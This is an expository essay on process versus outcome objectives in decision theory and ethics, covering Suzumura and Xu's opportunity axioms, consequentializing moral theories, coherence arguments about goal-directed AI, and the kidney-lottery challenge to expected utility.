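If A and B differ in several options, we can turn A into B by replacing the options found only in A with those found only in B, one at a time. Each new menu is as good for choosing x as the one before it, so by transitivity A and B are equally good for choosing x. For example, if x is curry, {curry, soup, pie} becomes {curry, salad, pie} and then {curry, salad, stew}. Menus of size one need no argument, since the only such menu that offers x is {x}.

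Suzumura and Xu (2006), in *Consequentialism and Non-Consequentialism*, add that under these two axioms, having more options when the outcome is x must always make things better, always make things worse, or never make a difference. If curry from {curry, soup} is better than curry alone, then adding pie to both menus shows that curry from all three is better than curry from {curry, pie}. Going from two options to three is therefore also an improvement, as is every later addition, so the "local" axioms are enough to settle the matter for every menu. If choosing x from even one larger menu is no better and no worse than choosing it from {x}, the number of options never matters for x.

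### Four types of preference

Suzumura and Xu define two types of consequentialism and two of non-consequentialism. Each type consists of exactly the complete and transitive rankings that satisfy Independence, Simple Indifference and the further axioms in the right-hand column. Two outcomes "tie" if they are equally good when each is the only option available.

| Type | How it ranks (x, A) against (y, B) | Further axioms |
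|---|---|---|
| Extreme consequentialism | By outcome only | Local Indifference |
| Strong consequentialism | By outcome, and by number of options if the outcomes tie | Local Strict Monotonicity, Robustness |
| Extreme non-consequentialism | By number of options only | Local Strict Monotonicity, Indifference of No-choice Situations |
| Strong non-consequentialism | By number of options, and by outcome if the numbers are equal | Simple Preference for Opportunities |

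Robustness gives priority to outcomes. If curry is better than soup when each is the only dish on its menu, curry stays better however many dishes are added to the soup menu. By Local Strict Monotonicity, adding dishes to the curry menu only increases curry's advantage. Under Indifference of No-choice Situations, by contrast, all outcomes are equally good when each is the only option. Independence keeps them equally good as both menus grow by the same number of dishes, so one can be better than another only if its menu has more dishes.

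Given the two shared axioms, Simple Preference for Opportunities implies Local Strict Monotonicity, so the latter does not need to be assumed separately. Simple Preference for Opportunities ranks (x, {x, y}) above (y, {y}), and adding z to both menus preserves the ranking, so (x, {x, y, z}) is better than (y, {y, z}). By Simple Indifference, (y, {y, z}) is as good as (y, {x, y}), which Simple Preference for Opportunities also ranks above (x, {x}). Choosing x from three options is therefore better than having x with no choice.

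The names can be misleading. Strong consequentialism is a process objective, because it ranks two identical lunches differently if one was chosen from a longer menu. Moral philosophers who call themselves non-consequentialists usually have in mind duties such as not lying, which none of the seven axioms covers.

### Curry with no choice, or soup with plenty

Let x be curry, y soup and z pie, and suppose the customer prefers curry to soup when each is the only option, so that (x, {x}) ≻ (y, {y}). An extreme non-consequentialist finds all outcomes equally good when there is no choice, so her row in the table instead describes a customer who is indifferent between curry alone and soup alone. Each cell gives the better pair.

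| Type | (x, {x}) or (y, {x, y, z}) | (x, {x, y}) or (y, {y, z}) | (x, {x}) or (x, {x, y}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme consequentialist | (x, {x}) | (x, {x, y}) | Equally good |
| Strong consequentialist | (x, {x}) | (x, {x, y}) | (x, {x, y}) |
| Strong non-consequentialist | (y, {x, y, z}) | (x, {x, y}) | (x, {x, y}) |
| Extreme non-consequentialist | (y, {x, y, z}) | Equally good | (x, {x, y}) |

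In the first comparison, both consequentialists prefer the curry, and both non-consequentialists prefer three options to one. In the second, both menus have two options, so the strong non-consequentialist decides by her preference for curry. Only the third comparison separates the two consequentialists. The lunch is the same in both cases, and of the two, only the strong consequentialist cares that she could have had soup.

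All four rankings are complete and transitive and satisfy Independence and Simple Indifference, so requiring a consistent ranking gives no reason to prefer one to another. The extreme consequentialist denies that having a choice is ever worth anything when the result is the same. The strong consequentialist and the strong non-consequentialist both think it can be, but they disagree about whether it can make up for a worse result.

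It can also be hard to tell from people's choices which type they are. When a customer chooses from a menu, every dish-menu pair she compares has the same menu, so the number of options cannot favour one dish over another. The two consequentialists and the strong non-consequentialist would all choose curry whenever it was available. Their choices would differ only if they could choose between canteens, or between a set lunch and a full menu.

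### What the axioms leave out

Independence already excludes some familiar ways of caring about process. If menus A and B both offer x and y, adding to each menu the options found only on the other turns both into A ∪ B. Independence therefore requires the customer to rank x and y the same way on both menus. This is Sandbu's process-separability, with menus as the processes. It rules out the menu-dependent preferences of the polite diner, who will not take the last apple.

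Sen's tea guest also violates Independence, in the case where A and B are the same menu. He prefers having tea with an acquaintance to staying at home, but not if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. Suzumura and Xu acknowledge this exception and attribute it to the extra option's "epistemic value", meaning what the chooser learns from it.

Simple Indifference has exceptions too. Someone who has to travel by car may not mind if the only alternative is another car that differs only in its serial number, but she may be very unhappy if the alternative is a comfortable train. If so, she prefers (car, {car, identical car}) to (car, {car, train}), although both menus have two options.

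Counting options is a poor measure of choice in general. A buyer who can choose between a blue car and one in a slightly darker blue has two options, but hardly more freedom than a buyer who can have only the first. Similarity between options is also a problem for Independence. Adding lentil soup to {curry, tomato soup} widens the choice less than adding it to {curry, pie}, so a customer who was indifferent between choosing curry from the first menu and choosing it from the second may prefer the second once lentil soup is added to both.

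All four types also satisfy a monotonicity condition: choosing x from a menu is never worse than choosing it from a smaller part of that menu. The garden-party guest's preferences conflict with this condition, since she would rather be given the comfortable chair than choose it over a hard one. Even the pair (comfortable chair, {comfortable chair}) describes her case badly. It shows that she had no choice but not that somebody chose for her, so it would fit just as well if there were only one chair in the garden.

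Omitting motive is a more serious problem for virtue objectives. An athlete who refuses to dope out of honesty and one who refuses out of fear of needles both choose a clean race from a menu that also contains a doped one. Their extended alternatives are identical, since each consists of the same outcome chosen from the same menu, so no ranking of extended alternatives can distinguish the two athletes.

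### Trading a better result for more options

The two strong types also give absolute priority to either outcomes or opportunities. A strong consequentialist would give up any number of options for a slightly better lunch, while a strong non-consequentialist would give up any improvement in her lunch for one more option. Suzumura and Xu (2000) allow for preferences between these extremes in *Consequences, Opportunities, and Generalized Consequentialism and Non-consequentialism*, which appeared in its final form in 2003.

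They keep Independence and Simple Indifference and replace the other axioms with Simple Monotonicity, their name for the condition that the garden-party guest violates. When there are finitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive ranking satisfies these three axioms if and only if there are functions u and f such that

(x, A) ≿ (y, B) if and only if f(u(x), |A|) ≥ f(u(y), |B|)

Here u(x) is the utility of having x with no choice, |A| is the number of options in A, and f combines the two. Raising either one never lowers f. In addition, adding the same number of options to both menus must leave the comparison unchanged:

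f(u(x), i) ≥ f(u(y), j) if and only if f(u(x), i + k) ≥ f(u(y), j + k)

for all menu sizes that the number of outcomes allows.

Suppose curry has utility 5, soup has utility 3, and each option on the menu is worth c, so that a meal with utility u from a menu of n options scores f(u, n) = u + cn. Curry from a menu of one scores 5 + c. Soup from a menu of three scores 3 + 3c, which is higher if c is more than 1, while soup from a menu of two scores 3 + 2c, which is higher only if c is more than 2. A customer with c = 1.5 would accept soup in return for two extra options but not for one. Neither a strong consequentialist nor a strong non-consequentialist could have these preferences. If c is 0, only the meal matters, as for an extreme consequentialist. For an extreme non-consequentialist, f is just the number of options.

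Independence, the requirement about adding options to both menus, implies that a customer who prefers soup from a menu of two to curry alone must also prefer soup from a menu of eleven to curry from a menu of ten. Many people would give up a slightly better lunch to have some choice instead of none, but not to have an eleventh dish to choose from. They violate Independence, even though their preferences can be complete and transitive and they trade results against options in an ordinary way. The 2003 theorem therefore covers only trade-offs in which an extra option counts for as much on a long menu as on a short one.

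In *Talking Freedom of Choice Seriously*, Cato (2006) relaxes another restriction by extending the framework to several opportunity sets at once, since people face many menus and may consider some more important than others. For example, someone might care a great deal about having a choice of careers but not at all about a choice of toothpastes.

### Other people's options, and other parts of the process

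People may also care about the options another person had. In their 2006 survey, Suzumura and Xu discuss a version of the ultimatum game in which the first player picks a rule for dividing money, such as 80% for herself and 20% for the other player, and the second player then decides how much money there will be to divide. The players could end up with 8 and 2 whether 80:20 was the only rule available or the first player could have chosen an equal split. The payoffs are the same, but experimenters have found that second players behave very differently in the two situations.

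Suzumura and Xu describe this with triples of the payoffs, the rule, and the set of rules from which the first player chose. The second player may prefer the unequal split when it was the only one available, because the first player then did not pass over a fairer one. A larger menu makes the same result worse for her, contrary to Simple Monotonicity, but the menu belongs to the first player and she is judging how that player used it.

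Rankings of extended alternatives also bear on group decisions. Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that combine members' rankings of three or more outcomes into a group ranking. If members may have any rankings, no rule can meet three conditions at once: respecting unanimous preferences, comparing two outcomes only by how members rank those two, and having no dictator, a member whose strict preferences always prevail. The survey shows that the theorem also holds for extended alternatives if everyone is an extreme consequentialist. If the group is sure to contain both an extreme and a strong consequentialist, versions of the three conditions become compatible. The rule that satisfies them follows the strong consequentialist whenever she prefers one outcome to the other when neither comes with a choice, and the extreme consequentialist whenever she is indifferent.

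This rule is consistent, but few people would call it fair. When the group chooses from a particular menu, the strong consequentialist gets her way unless she is indifferent between the outcomes. The only reason she doesn't count as a dictator is that the group can overrule her about the value of a longer menu when she is indifferent between the outcomes.

Judging societies only by people's well-being can still take opportunities into account if well-being is defined to depend on them. Iwata (2014), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, defines well-being over pairs of outcomes and opportunity sets, so a person can be better off for having had a choice even if she ends up with the same thing. Iwata also proves that the presence of a consequentialist or a non-consequentialist affects whether two standard theorems about such evaluations hold.

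A broader approach includes the decision procedure in the description of a social state. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, traces the idea to Arrow, who observed that someone might prefer to reach a given distribution of goods through a free market rather than government rationing. Suzumura writes (x, θ) for outcome x reached by mechanism θ, and lets people rank such pairs. In his example, a father can cut a cake into three equal pieces for his children, or let them discuss how to divide it fairly. If they agree on equal pieces, each child gets the same amount of cake either way, but only the second procedure gives the children a right to take part in the decision.

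He and Prasanta Pattanaik also imagine a planning board that gives each person exactly the goods she would have obtained through voluntary exchange, but nobody has any say in the matter. An objective over pairs (x, θ) can distinguish this arrangement from voluntary exchange, however many options there are.

Suzumura accepts that one can bring procedures into the theory by describing social states more fully, but warns that the extension is "neither trivial nor mechanical". Part of the difficulty is that mechanisms have less structure than menus. Independence and Simple Indifference restrict preferences tightly because one can add the same dish to two menus and count the dishes on each. Mechanisms such as "the father decides" and "the children discuss it" contain nothing to count, and there is no obvious way to add the same thing to both.

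## Whether every way of acting can be redescribed as pursuing an outcome

A runner who would rather lose than cheat and a shopkeeper who gives up a cent to stay honest both rank outcomes consistently if the description of each outcome includes enough about how it came about. If every way of acting can be redescribed like this, the difference between outcome objectives and process objectives may be only verbal, because someone who cares about process would be pursuing outcomes with longer descriptions.

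### A utility function for any behaviour

A short construction seems to settle the matter. Take any agent and write down its policy. Then assign a utility to each history h:

U(h) = 1 if every act in h is the one that the policy prescribes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows its policy gets a utility of 1 however the world responds. No other policy can do better, because 1 is the highest possible value. The agent therefore maximizes expected utility, whether it is a chess champion, a monk or a robot that twitches according to a list of random numbers.

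The preferences that U describes also meet all three consistency conditions. They rank histories completely and transitively, expected utility represents them, and the agent never does worse by this ranking than it could have, because it always gets the best history.

Scoring acts one at a time takes more care, because an agent can sometimes score higher by departing from its policy. Suppose the policy ends a game at the second move, and each act that fits the policy earns one point. An agent that follows the policy scores 2. A rival that departs from it at the second move, keeps the game going and then follows it for eight more moves scores 9. For the first agent to be a maximizer, the scoring has to stop awarding points after the first departure. An even simpler construction gives every history the same utility, so that no act is ever worse than another.

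Both constructions concern what an agent does, but the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to what it prefers, including its preferences between lotteries it will never be offered. A traveller who prefers one complete history to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first violates transitivity. U does not make her preferences transitive, because it only supplies preferences that would make sense of her behaviour if she had them.

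### From consistency to goals

AI safety researchers have debated this construction because it bears on what advanced AI systems will be like. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that strong enough optimization will remove any inconsistency people could predict in an agent's behaviour, since such inconsistencies lead to needless losses. Some readers took this to mean that any highly intelligent system must have goals in the ordinary sense, but Rohin Shah objected. An online reply to him, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, sets out his argument in two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system may maximize a utility function without being goal-directed.

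In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely. The twitching robot does not behave this way. A robot that has the goal of twitching as much as possible would protect its battery, but this one lets its battery run down, and the utility function U still assigns the maximum value to that history.

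The online reply accepts Shah's argument as sound but argues that it misses a connection between the axioms and goals. Grace likewise thinks the case for consistency implies some force towards goal-directed behaviour. Training might supply such a force, since a system graded on its results is unlikely to keep a habit of paying to travel in circles. But this explanation depends on the developer's decision to grade results, and a developer who graded conduct would put the same kind of pressure on conduct.

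Richard Ngo sided with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), and distinguished preferences about complete histories from preferences about states of the world at a single moment. No behaviour can reveal an inconsistency in preferences about complete histories. Behaviour can reveal one in preferences about momentary states, but such preferences can't capture many reasonable goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years, and the state of the world at the end might not show whether anybody did. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who care about duty or virtue are also better described as caring about histories, and that almost everyone reasons in these ways some of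 the time.

Even preferences about states rule out less behaviour than they seem to. The traveller who pays her way from Amsterdam back to Amsterdam arrives older and with memories of the trip, so she never returns to exactly the state she left. A critic can call her inconsistent only by ignoring such differences, and none of the axioms determines which ones to ignore. Ngo concluded that talking about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective, would be better than predicting behaviour from formal consistency. In a later note, Ngo lost confidence in the two definitions of consistency but stood by the broad argument.

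Wei Dai replied that one should group histories before applying the axioms, putting two histories in the same group if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Nobody cares whether the robot twitches according to list R or some other list R′, so both histories fall into one group, and no utility function over groups can give the highest score to R alone.

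Dai's grouping gives the axioms something to exclude, but only if we also assume that agents are not indifferent to nearly everything, since a utility function that treats all groups as equally good still fits the robot. The grouping does not favour outcome objectives. Referees, rivals and sports federations care whether an athlete won her medal cleanly, so a clean win and a doped win fall into different groups. A utility function can therefore still represent the athlete's preference for winning cleanly, even though the one tailored to the robot's twitching is excluded. The grouping also depends on which optimizers exist and what they care about, which are matters of fact, not logic.

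### Turning a ban on lying into a ranking

Moral philosophers have a similar technique, called consequentializing. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, describes it as taking whatever a theory counts as relevant to whether an act is right and using it to rank outcomes. For example, a theory on which people must keep their promises becomes one on which a broken promise makes an outcome worse. The "outcome" here is everything that would be the case if the agent acted, including the act itself.

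An absolute ban on lying is harder to redescribe as pursuing an outcome. Suppose Ana can stop five colleagues from telling one lie each by telling an equally serious lie herself. The ban requires her to refuse, but if outcomes with fewer lies rank higher, she should lie. Giving every lie more weight does not help, since five lies still outweigh one. If the ranking instead counted Ana's lies as worse than anyone else's, then Ben, who is under the same ban, would have to lie whenever doing so would prevent one of Ana's lies. Each agent therefore needs a separate ranking, on which that agent's own lies are the worst.

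The ranking must also change with time. Suppose Ana will tell five lies tomorrow unless she tells one today. If her ranking treats her own lies as the worst thing, she should lie today so that she tells fewer overall, but the ban on lying forbids that too. To match the ban, her ranking today must put lying today below everything else, and her ranking tomorrow must put lying tomorrow below everything else.

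| What makes an outcome worse | One lie now to stop five by others | One lie now to stop five of her own |
|---|---|---|
| More lies | Lie | Lie |
| More lies by the agent | Refuse | Lie |
| A lie by the agent now | Refuse | Refuse |

S. A. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) describes the result roughly as each agent assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies. Taken literally, this makes the total disvalue of one lie the same as that of five. A lexical ranking works better, because it compares outcomes first by whether the agent lies now and uses other considerations only to break ties. Such a ranking violates continuity when the options include lotteries, as does an athlete's absolute aversion to doping.

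Philosophers have several reasons for redescribing other moral theories as consequentialist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*. Some hope to avoid utilitarianism's harsher verdicts while keeping what they find attractive in it, such as the idea that people may always bring about the outcome they ought to prefer. Paul Hurley denies that this idea is attractive. Seth Lazar wants to apply decision theory to moral duties when people are uncertain of the facts. James Dreier holds that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case differ only in notation, as 100 degrees Celsius differs from 212 degrees Fahrenheit. If he is right, and every plausible theory has a consequentialist version with the same verdicts, then the contrast in ethics between outcomes and ways of acting is only verbal.

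### Brown's three conditions

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some moral theories have no such twin. The argument has five steps:

1. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if it maximizes the good. "The good" means the one thing that ought to be maximized, if there is exactly one.
2. The outcome of an act is the entire possible world that would result from it. A theory of the good is a complete and transitive ranking of worlds.
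3. For each agent i and each finite menu A of worlds, a moral theory determines a set R_i(A) of right choices. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking on which R_i(A) always consists of the best worlds in A.
4. There is such a ranking if and only if the theory meets three conditions:
   - Agent neutrality. The same choices are right for everyone, so R_i(A) = R_j(A).
   - No moral dilemmas. Every menu offers at least one right choice, so R_i(A) is never empty.
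   - Dominance. If x is right and y is wrong on one menu, y is not right on any menu that includes x.
5. Familiar moral theories violate each of these conditions, so no theory of the good can reproduce their verdicts.

The first step lets consequentialists count anything they like as part of the good. This does not make their view empty. Brown compares it to a claim about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning bodies released. "The substance released in burning is released in burning" sounds trivially true but is false, because there is no such substance. Consequentialism is likewise false if nothing ought to be maximized, or if several things ought to be.

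Dominance is WARP applied to right choices, which helps explain the fourth step. Say that y is at least as good as x if y is right when x is the only alternative. This ranking is complete because there are no dilemmas. Now suppose it is not transitive, so that z is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as x, but z is not at least as good as x. Then z is wrong when only x and z are available, so by dominance z is also wrong when all three are. If y were right among the three, z would be wrong against y alone by dominance, but z is right against y alone, so y must be wrong among the three. Similar reasoning rules out x. None of the three is then right, which contradicts the assumption that there are no dilemmas.

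Ana's ban on lying violates agent neutrality. If the only options are a world where only Ana lies and one where only Ben lies, she must choose the second and he the first. Absolute prohibitions can also create dilemmas. If lying and breaking promises are both always wrong, someone who has promised to tell a lie cannot avoid acting wrongly.

Dominance fails for theories on which an act is right if its outcome is good enough. Suppose an act is right if and only if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best available act. If the available acts produce 120, 100 and 80 units of well-being, the threshold is 96, so producing 100 is right and producing 80 is wrong. If an act that produces 60 units replaces the one that produces 120, the threshold falls to 80, and producing 80 becomes right even though producing 100 is still possible.

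A more generous theory, proposed by Theodore Sider, also violates dominance. It says an act is right if it produces the greatest total benefit, counting either everyone or everyone except the agent. Suppose the possible outcomes are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the first number is the agent's benefit and the second is another person's. If all three are available, (0, 1) is right, because nothing is better for the other person, and (1, 0) is wrong. If (1, 1) is removed, (1, 0) becomes right as well, because the two remaining totals are equal.

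### How far the limits reach

The obvious way to accommodate Ana is to rank pairs of a world and an agent, so that the same world can be better from Ben's position than from hers. Brown replies that too many rankings then fit the same verdicts. Nobody ever has to choose between one world from Ana's position and another from Ben's, so reordering those pairs changes no verdict, and there is no longer exactly one thing to maximize. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone ought to maximize the same good, but it matters less for a single agent, whose objective can be hers alone. At each moment, Ana acts on a complete and transitive ranking.

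Some philosophers deny that bans like Ana's require relative values. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that some versions of duty-based ethics do not ask each agent to be specially concerned about her own acts. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, defends a form of consequentialism that combines neutral values with constraints on what agents may do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard's approach distinguishes outcomes partly by how they appear to the agent, so the outcomes can be relative to her even if the values are not.

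Whether dominance ever applies depends on which choices the model includes. A possible world is complete, so it already includes which options the agent had. The world in which somebody settles for 80 units when she could have had 120 is therefore different from the world in which she settles for 80 when the worst alternative was 60. If the model includes only choices that people could really face, no world appears on two different menus, and dominance never applies. Brown avoids this by counting every combination of an agent and a set of worlds as a choice, including impossible ones, and acknowledges that agent neutrality might otherwise rule nothing out. How finely one describes outcomes thus determines whether the satisficing theory can be redescribed as pursuing an outcome, just as it determines whether the polite diner's choices violate WARP.

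Moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, are harder to redescribe as pursuing an outcome. A complete and transitive ranking of a finite menu always puts something at the top, however finely one describes the options. One could make every option wrong by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, as Martin Peterson has suggested, but that gives up a consistent ranking. The alternative is to deny, as Dreier does, that theories with dilemmas are plausible. Yet a person in a dilemma still does something, so the all-histories construction fits her behaviour even if no ranking fits her moral view.

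### Redescription in reverse

The technique also works in the other direction, redescribing the pursuit of an outcome as following a rule about how to act. Let u be a utility function over final states, and consider the rule "act as a maximizer of u would". Somebody who follows this rule perfectly does exactly what a maximizer of u does. For example, a chess player who wants to win could make the same moves as a player who does not care about winning but wants to play the way someone who cared would.

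The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about moral theories. On one reading of Kant, an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we add the assumption that an act shows proper respect if and only if it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, we get a Kantian theory that gives the same verdicts as classical utilitarianism. Matching verdicts therefore can't show whether outcomes or respect is more basic, because if consequentializing proved that morality is really about outcomes, "Kantianizing" would prove equally well that it is really about respect.

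The all-histories construction also does not turn process objectives into outcome objectives as Sen's distinction defines them, because U depends on every act in the history, not just the final state. If a lie leaves no trace in the final state, no ranking of final states can explain why Ana refuses to tell it. The contrast between process and outcome disappears only if "outcome" covers the whole history, and then the word no longer excludes anything the agent does.

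### Explanation, simplicity and new cases

Two descriptions may fit everything an agent has done so far and still lead to different predictions. Suppose the chess player blunders. If she wants to win, she will look for the best way to recover. If she wants to play a game without mistakes, she has already failed and has no reason to prefer one remaining move to another. A flawless game would have been consistent with both objectives, so her behaviour after a mistake is evidence about which one she has.

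Descriptions that match in every possible case, mistakes included, can differ only in what they explain or how simply they explain it. The dispute about explanation is whether it is wrong for Ana to lie because she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't, or whether she ought to prefer that outcome because lying is wrong. W. D. Ross thought that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong. More recently, Christopher Howard has objected that outcome-based explanations focus on the agent when they should focus on the victim. Someone who refuses to kill one person to stop the mafia from killing five should be moved by the worth of the person in front of her, rather than by a wish to avoid being a killer herself.

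The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that both explanations may belong to a single chain: the victim's worth explains why the agent ought to prefer not to kill him, and that preference explains why killing him is wrong. This shows that the outcome-based explanation is possible, but not that the preference is a necessary step in it. A critic may fairly ask why the victim's worth could not make the killing wrong directly.

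The order of explanation can matter in practice because it affects what would change a person's mind. A believer who thinks that right acts are those God wills, and that God wills the greatest happiness, agrees with a utilitarian about which acts are right. If she became convinced that God wills cruelty, she would have to change her judgments about them, but the utilitarian would not.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, build this difference into the formal representation of moral theories. They show that two parameters can represent any theory in a very large class: which properties of the options matter in each context, and how they matter. A theory's verdicts do not always determine its parameters, a problem they call the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content". As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains, their approach splits a finely described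 alternative into an option and the context in which the agent chooses it. It can therefore represent the polite diner and a diner who just dislikes single apples as making the same choices for different reasons, whereas a utility function over finely described outcomes would give both diners the same numbers.

Another test is whether the redescription is simpler than a record of the behaviour. An agent that makes twenty yes-or-no choices in a row can do so in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. A utility function that assigns 1 only to the sequence the agent actually chose has to list all twenty choices, so it is no shorter than the record, and it doesn't help predict the twenty-first choice. "She wants to win" is short and predicts moves that nobody has seen her make, but "she never says what she believes to be false" is also short and predictive. The test therefore rules out the twitching robot's utility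 function without favouring outcomes over processes in general.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turn a related idea into a measurement. They compare how likely a given policy is to result from picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it with how likely the same policy is to result from picking a policy at random.

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

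If both sources are equally likely beforehand, G equals p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that π came from a random reward. A policy with p = 0.8 scores 4. One experiment used 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions. Half were solved for optimal policies, the rest were assigned random policies, and classifiers were trained to tell the two apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, which random policies did more often.

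This measure scores a policy by how readily typical reward functions produce it, so it does not matter that every policy fits some utility function. The measure does not separate outcome objectives from process objectives, though. A reward function can penalize fouls, so a policy of avoiding them might score highly too. The scores also depend on which reward functions one treats as typical. Xu and Rivera use a variant in which only a few states or transitions carry significant reward, because they expect it to favour policies that look further ahead.

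### Which differences between outcomes count

Someone still has to decide how finely to describe outcomes. John Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when he can only go mountaineering or stay at home, he goes mountaineering because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

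Maurice's preferences are circular if staying at home counts as a single outcome. They are transitive if staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. His ranking from best to worst is then home (Rome declined), Rome, mountaineering, home (mountains declined). Under Broome's proposal, Maurice may draw this distinction if it can be rational to mind being a coward, and it surely can. Someone who had the same circular preferences because she disliked staying at home on even-numbered dates probably couldn't defend them this way.

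Broome's rule, like Dai's, ignores some differences between histories, but it uses a different standard to decide which ones matter. Dai counts a difference if some optimizer is likely to care about it, while Broome counts it if caring about it could be rational. A powerful optimizer's pointless obsession would therefore add a distinction under Dai's rule but not under Broome's.

The main objection is that this brings substantive values into a theory meant to be formal. Hume held that reason alone cannot condemn a desire, so his followers will not accept that some preferences are irrational even when they are fully consistent with one another.

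The objection is correct, but avoiding it weakens the theory. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between staying at home having declined Rome and staying at home having declined the mountains, because the two belong to different menus. His behaviour can therefore never conflict with the ranking of the four outcomes. Any circle of choices can be redescribed in the same way, so if every difference may count, transitivity rules out no pattern of behaviour. A follower of Hume can keep the theory purely formal only by accepting that people's choices can never show that they violate it.

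A compromise is to let agents decide which differences matter to them. Maurice is then inconsistent only if he admits that home is the same to him either way. This keeps outside values out of the theory and still identifies people who are confused by their own standards. However, it depends on honest answers, and it counts preferences based on even-numbered dates as consistent if the person sincerely cares about such dates.

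Broome's standard is more demanding, but it still permits preferences about process. An athlete may prefer a clean win to a doped one, prefer the doped one, or be indifferent between them. A critic who insists that the two wins are the same outcome has to show that it would be irrational to prefer either, and saying "I only care about the medal" does not show that.

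## Risk when the process is part of the outcome

A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Many people think it would be better to toss a fair coin than to give the kidney to either of them outright. One patient dies whatever the hospital does, but with the toss, the patient who dies had a chance. The economist Peter Diamond challenged expected utility theory with a problem of this kind in 1967, and Bradley and Stefánsson work through the kidney version in *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015).

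The hospital ranks the toss first and the two outright gifts tied below it. This ranking is complete and transitive, so it is coherent in the sense of being consistent, but expected utility may not be able to represent it.

If Ann's claim were twice as strong as Bob's, Broome would have the hospital hold a lottery that gives her a two-thirds chance of winning. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) discusses an objection by James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood, who find such weighted lotteries unacceptable for indivisible goods.

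### The clash with independence

Let A be the outcome in which Ann gets the kidney and B the outcome in which Bob does. The toss, L, is the lottery ½A + ½B. The hospital prefers the toss to either outcome (L ≻ A and L ≻ B).

1. By completeness, A ≿ B or B ≿ A. Suppose first that A ≿ B.
2. By independence, mixing both sides equally with A preserves the ranking, so ½A + ½A ≿ ½B + ½A.
3. The left side gives A whatever happens, so it is just A. The right side is L.
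4. Therefore A ≿ L, which contradicts L ≻ A.
5. Suppose instead that B ≿ A. Mixing both sides equally with B gives B ≿ L, which contradicts L ≻ B.

The same problem shows up in the utilities, because the hospital's preferences would require ½u(A) + ½u(B) to be greater than both u(A) and u(B), and the average of two numbers cannot exceed both. If the hospital finds A and B equally good, then under expected utility theory the toss is exactly as good as either.

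Some weaker theories have the same problem. Lara Buchak replaces expected utility with a rule that also takes account of an agent's attitude to risk, and this rule allows the choices in Allais's paradox. But Bradley and Stefánsson point out that her rule also never values a lottery above its best prize, so it cannot favour the toss.

### Writing the toss into the outcome

The obvious repair is to distinguish "Ann receives the kidney after a fair toss" from "Ann receives it outright", and likewise for Bob. If the two outcomes with a toss have utility 1 and the two without have utility 0, tossing has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and giving the kidney to either patient outright has one of 0. The derivation now fails at step 3, because the toss that the hospital prefers has the outcomes "Ann, after a fair toss" and "Bob, after a fair toss", so it is no longer a mixture of "Ann, outright"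 and "Bob, outright". Broome supports this repair, and it meets his condition that someone could rationally care about the added difference.

However, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers preferences over all lotteries on the set of outcomes. Once "Ann, after a fair toss" is in that set, the hospital has to rank a lottery that yields it with certainty, even though a toss that Ann is certain to win is not fair.

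The problem is easier to see in Leonard Savage's theory, the standard version of expected utility theory for cases where the probabilities aren't given. An act in this theory assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and the agent is uncertain which state is actual. The agent must rank every such assignment, including constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state, as in the last row of this table. Constant acts connect preferences over acts to preferences over outcomes, because one outcome is better than another if the agent would rather have it in every state.

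| Act | A toss would land heads | A toss would land tails | There is no coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ann | Ann, outright | Ann, outright | Ann, outright |
| Toss for it | Ann, after a fair toss | Bob, after a fair toss | Neither, because the kidney spoils |
| Constant act | Ann, after a fair toss | Ann, after a fair toss | Ann, after a fair toss |

The constant act is impossible for two reasons. In the last column, Ann wins a fair toss although nobody has a coin. She also gets the kidney whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Bob has no chance of getting it.

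Impossible gambles also arise for objectives that don't mention processes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, describes a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin can control the weather, but we can at least imagine a world where one does, whereas we can't imagine a fair toss in which nothing is tossed. The repair therefore adds contradictory acts to a theory that already had some far-fetched ones.

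### Preferences that no choice could reveal

Broome calls a preference "practical" if someone might have to choose between the alternatives. The hospital's preference for a fair toss over giving the kidney to Ann outright is practical. Its preference for "Ann, after a fair toss" over "Ann, outright" is non-practical, because nobody can choose who wins a fair toss. Once the toss is part of the outcome, expected utility theory requires preferences of both kinds.

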